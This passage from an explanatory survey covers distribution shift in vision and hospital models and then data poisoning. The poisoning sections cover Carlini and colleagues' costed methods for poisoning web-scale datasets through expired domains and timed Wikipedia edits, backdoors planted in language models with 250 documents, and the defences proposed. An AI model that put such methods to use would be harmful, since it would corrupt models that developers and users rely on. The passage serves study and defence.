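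More recent work starts from models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that its method averages 79.0 per cent accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 74.3 per cent for ERM. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a method that gives the classifier a description of the type of picture brings almost no gain with the largest models. There is little left to gain, since ERM with a large CLIP model averages 98.6 per cent on the benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, compared with 85.7 per cent for Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version.

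These scores may be a poor measure of how well models handle distribution shift. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the standard benchmarks are too easy for large pre-trained models, possibly because the pre-training data already contained similar or identical pictures. Sketches, for example, are not a new distribution for a model that has seen millions of them. The 2020 finding therefore holds for the networks of that time, but the newer results do not yet show whether specialised methods help large pre-trained models on data that are new to them.

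### Medical models in hospitals

Some of the best measurements of models in use come from American hospitals, many of which run the same software. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, trains predictive models on data from a few hospitals and offers them to its customers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's own figures with those from 22 outside studies covering over 2.3 million patients.

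The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

| Model | Epic's figure | Outside studies, pooled | Lowest and highest outside result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
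| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |

The deterioration model did about as well on average in outside studies as in Epic's own tests, while the model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, lost roughly half of its advantage over random guessing. Shift in the ordinary sense does not explain all of the differences. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life index included only cancer patients, among whom it may be harder to tell who will die soon. The sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, and Epic had tested it against a definition of sepsis that differed from the clinical one.

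Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. The AUROCs at the four health systems were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site.

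All four had first adjusted the model to their own past patients, so the study does not show how well the model would have performed there without adjustment. The study is consistent with the theoretical result that labelled examples from P remove much of the uncertainty that remains when examples come only from P′.

Even after this adjustment, the scores did not mean the same thing at every institution. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare at 37. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have missed many more cases. At Michigan, 13 per cent of patients whose scores passed the local cut-off had sepsis, compared with 26 per cent at Oregon Health & Science University.

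Two features of the study may make the model look better than it is. Doctors who see an alert may order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis, so an alert can itself lead to a patient being counted as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the change of model, which is some reassurance. They also followed Epic's advice to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, which excluded 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

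Research models that hospitals have not adopted show the same variety. *NeuroPlast* describes a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou. Its accuracy fell from 97.9 to 79.5 per cent on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. As in the sepsis study, the ranking carried over better than the cut-off. The AUROC was still 0.949, but the classifier wrongly identified pneumonia in about 41 per cent of people without it. A skin cancer model in the same paper detected 45 per cent of melanomas in data from Vienna but 19 per cent in data from Barcelona.

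All six studies in the review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found lower performance on outside data. In one, accuracy fell from 92.3 to 91.1 per cent. In another, the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly cleared fell from 94 to 70 per cent when the patients were older. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* found that models did no better on outside data than on internal data in every study that reported both, except in one small group of children. Performance therefore usually drops on outside data, but the drop can be negligible or severe, and a hospital can find out how large it will be only by testing the model on its own patients.

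### How much of a web-scale dataset outsiders could alter

Poisoning experiments usually start with poisoned examples already in the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could put poisoned examples there. They examined ten image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses with captions or names. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it.

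By spending $1,000 on expired domains, an attacker could have gained control of at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but 0.1 per cent of one dataset could already be bought on the day it was released. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images.

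That share amounts to some 40,000 images. To test the effect of fewer, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and left the captions unchanged. An attacker could have bought the addresses hosting all 1,000 for $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image in 60 per cent of trials. Attacks meant to get a harmless picture flagged as indecent worked more than 90 per cent of the time. The replaced images were a tiny share of the training data, as were the 250 documents used against language models.

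Text datasets have a similar weakness. Many include Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of all its articles. Editors soon undo most vandalism, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was taken. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have altered 6.5 per cent of English articles in a snapshot. Across other languages, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent. Limits on editing and bans on offending accounts would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

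These figures measure the opportunity for poisoning. The researchers edited no articles, and the addresses they bought returned only an error message. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method on two of the datasets. In one, they found a single website that had changed owners and now served different images, which were advertisements from a speculator in web addresses. In the other, they checked several thousand websites and found nothing malicious. This search covered only one method of attack and ended in 2022.

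### What dataset maintainers have changed

After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six of the datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The program most people use to download such datasets can now check the hashes and discard any image that does not match. Three comparable datasets released later in 2023 did not include hashes.

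Rejecting every image whose hash has changed discards many usable images, because most changes are harmless. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A user who requires matching hashes would therefore lose over 60 per cent of the images still available. Some hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image to get past them. Hashes also do not help if an image was already poisoned when the maintainers compiled the list.

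The researchers proposed that Wikipedia take articles in random order for its snapshots or hold each snapshot back while editors review it. They estimated that a day's delay would let editors undo 90 per cent of bad edits before release, compared with 50 per cent for a five-minute delay. They told Wikipedia about the problem and these remedies. General crawls of the web are harder to protect because there is no trusted original to compare them with and nobody reviews the changes.

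### Reported attempts

Poisoning succeeds only if the poisoned material gets into a training set and changes how the resulting model behaves, but reports often contain evidence only of the attempt.

Spam filters are an obvious target for poisoning because many learn from their users' reports. Anyone with enough accounts can mark spam as legitimate or a rival's newsletters as spam, and these false labels enter the training data unless the operator screens them. Nelson and colleagues' experimental attack on SpamBayes shows how much damage poisoned mail can do to such a filter, but it does not establish that spammers have succeeded against one in use.

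*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from an Israeli security institute, calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and gives four main cases. The earliest is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 whose behaviour changed rapidly as users interacted with it. Only in this case are outsiders supposed to have changed a system the public was using, and that system learned from live conversation. The memorandum also lists "manipulations" of Wikipedia and LAION, although Carlini and colleagues altered neither. Another case, on doses of the drug warfarin, comes from a research study.

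The remaining case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. The attempt is well documented, as the network has spread its material widely, including into Wikipedia in several languages. Hershkovitz is more cautious about whether this material reached a training set, writing only that developers may later scrape it or that chatbots may find it through a search. ExecutiveGov, an American trade news site, reports that research by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, found that popular chatbots cite the network's websites. This is evidence about what chatbots retrieve, but it leaves open whether the network has affected their training.

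In 2026 a loose movement set out to spoil training data as a protest against AI companies. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, some supporters want to flood the web with misleading text, and others discuss posting corrupted information for future models to train on. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures in ways that people barely notice but that interfere with training. The article names no model that these efforts have changed, and it notes that AI companies filter and review their data before training.

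The theory suggests that if thousands of people in such a movement each posted different falsehoods, the result would resemble random labelling errors, which do far less harm than coordinated poison at the same rate. A coordinated group would have a better chance with a subject on which little genuine text exists, because few documents would contradict it. The same applies to models trained on small, specialised datasets, which is why TechRadar names hospitals and banks as more attractive targets than general chatbots.

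### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can repeat a false claim for two different reasons. If developers trained the model on text containing the claim, the text may have changed the model's weights, and the model can then repeat the claim without looking anything up. If the chatbot has a search function, it can instead find web pages when a user asks a question and add passages from them to the question. The model then writes an answer based on those passages, without any change to its weights.

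Only the first is poisoning in the sense of tampering with training data. The second resembles evasion, since the attacker changes the input to a finished model. The remedies also differ. An operator can remove a website from search results at once, and the false answers that depended on it should stop. To undo the effect of training, the developer has to train the model further or retrain it from scratch without the offending text.

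When a model's answer links to a Pravda website, the model has usually retrieved the page through search. To test for an effect of training, an auditor could switch off the search function and repeat the question. If the model still makes the false claim, the auditor has to rule out other sources, because the Pravda network may be repeating claims that are common elsewhere. A model whose training data predate the network would make a useful comparison, although it would differ from newer models in many other ways.

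News reports often blur these distinctions. In explaining how data poisoning works, ExecutiveGov describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the chatbot will read. It also reports that attackers need only post 250 documents online to plant a backdoor in a language model of any size. Souly and colleagues put their 250 documents directly into the training data, and their largest model had 13 billion weights. A document posted online reaches the training data only if a crawler collects it and it passes the developer's filters, and nobody has published the odds of that for a leading commercial model.

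### Why a poisoned model is hard to recognise

None of these accounts, the latest from 2026, identifies a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) confirmed to have been changed by poisoning. When Carlini and colleagues published their work, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no attack has succeeded, because a successful one could easily go unnoticed.

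Unlike an experimenter, a company that has trained one very large model has no second model trained on clean data to compare it with. If its model makes a strange mistake, the cause may be poisoning, an accidental error in the data, a distribution shift since the data were collected, or chance. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal a backdoor either.

Finding suspicious documents in the training set does not prove that a model was successfully poisoned, since an attack can fail even after its documents enter the data, as Souly and colleagues' attack did with 100 documents. The most direct test is to remove the documents, retrain and compare the two models. This may take minutes for a spam filter, but for a frontier model it means repeating a very expensive training run. Even a clear difference would show only that the documents had an effect, since whoever wrote them may not have intended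 to influence a model.
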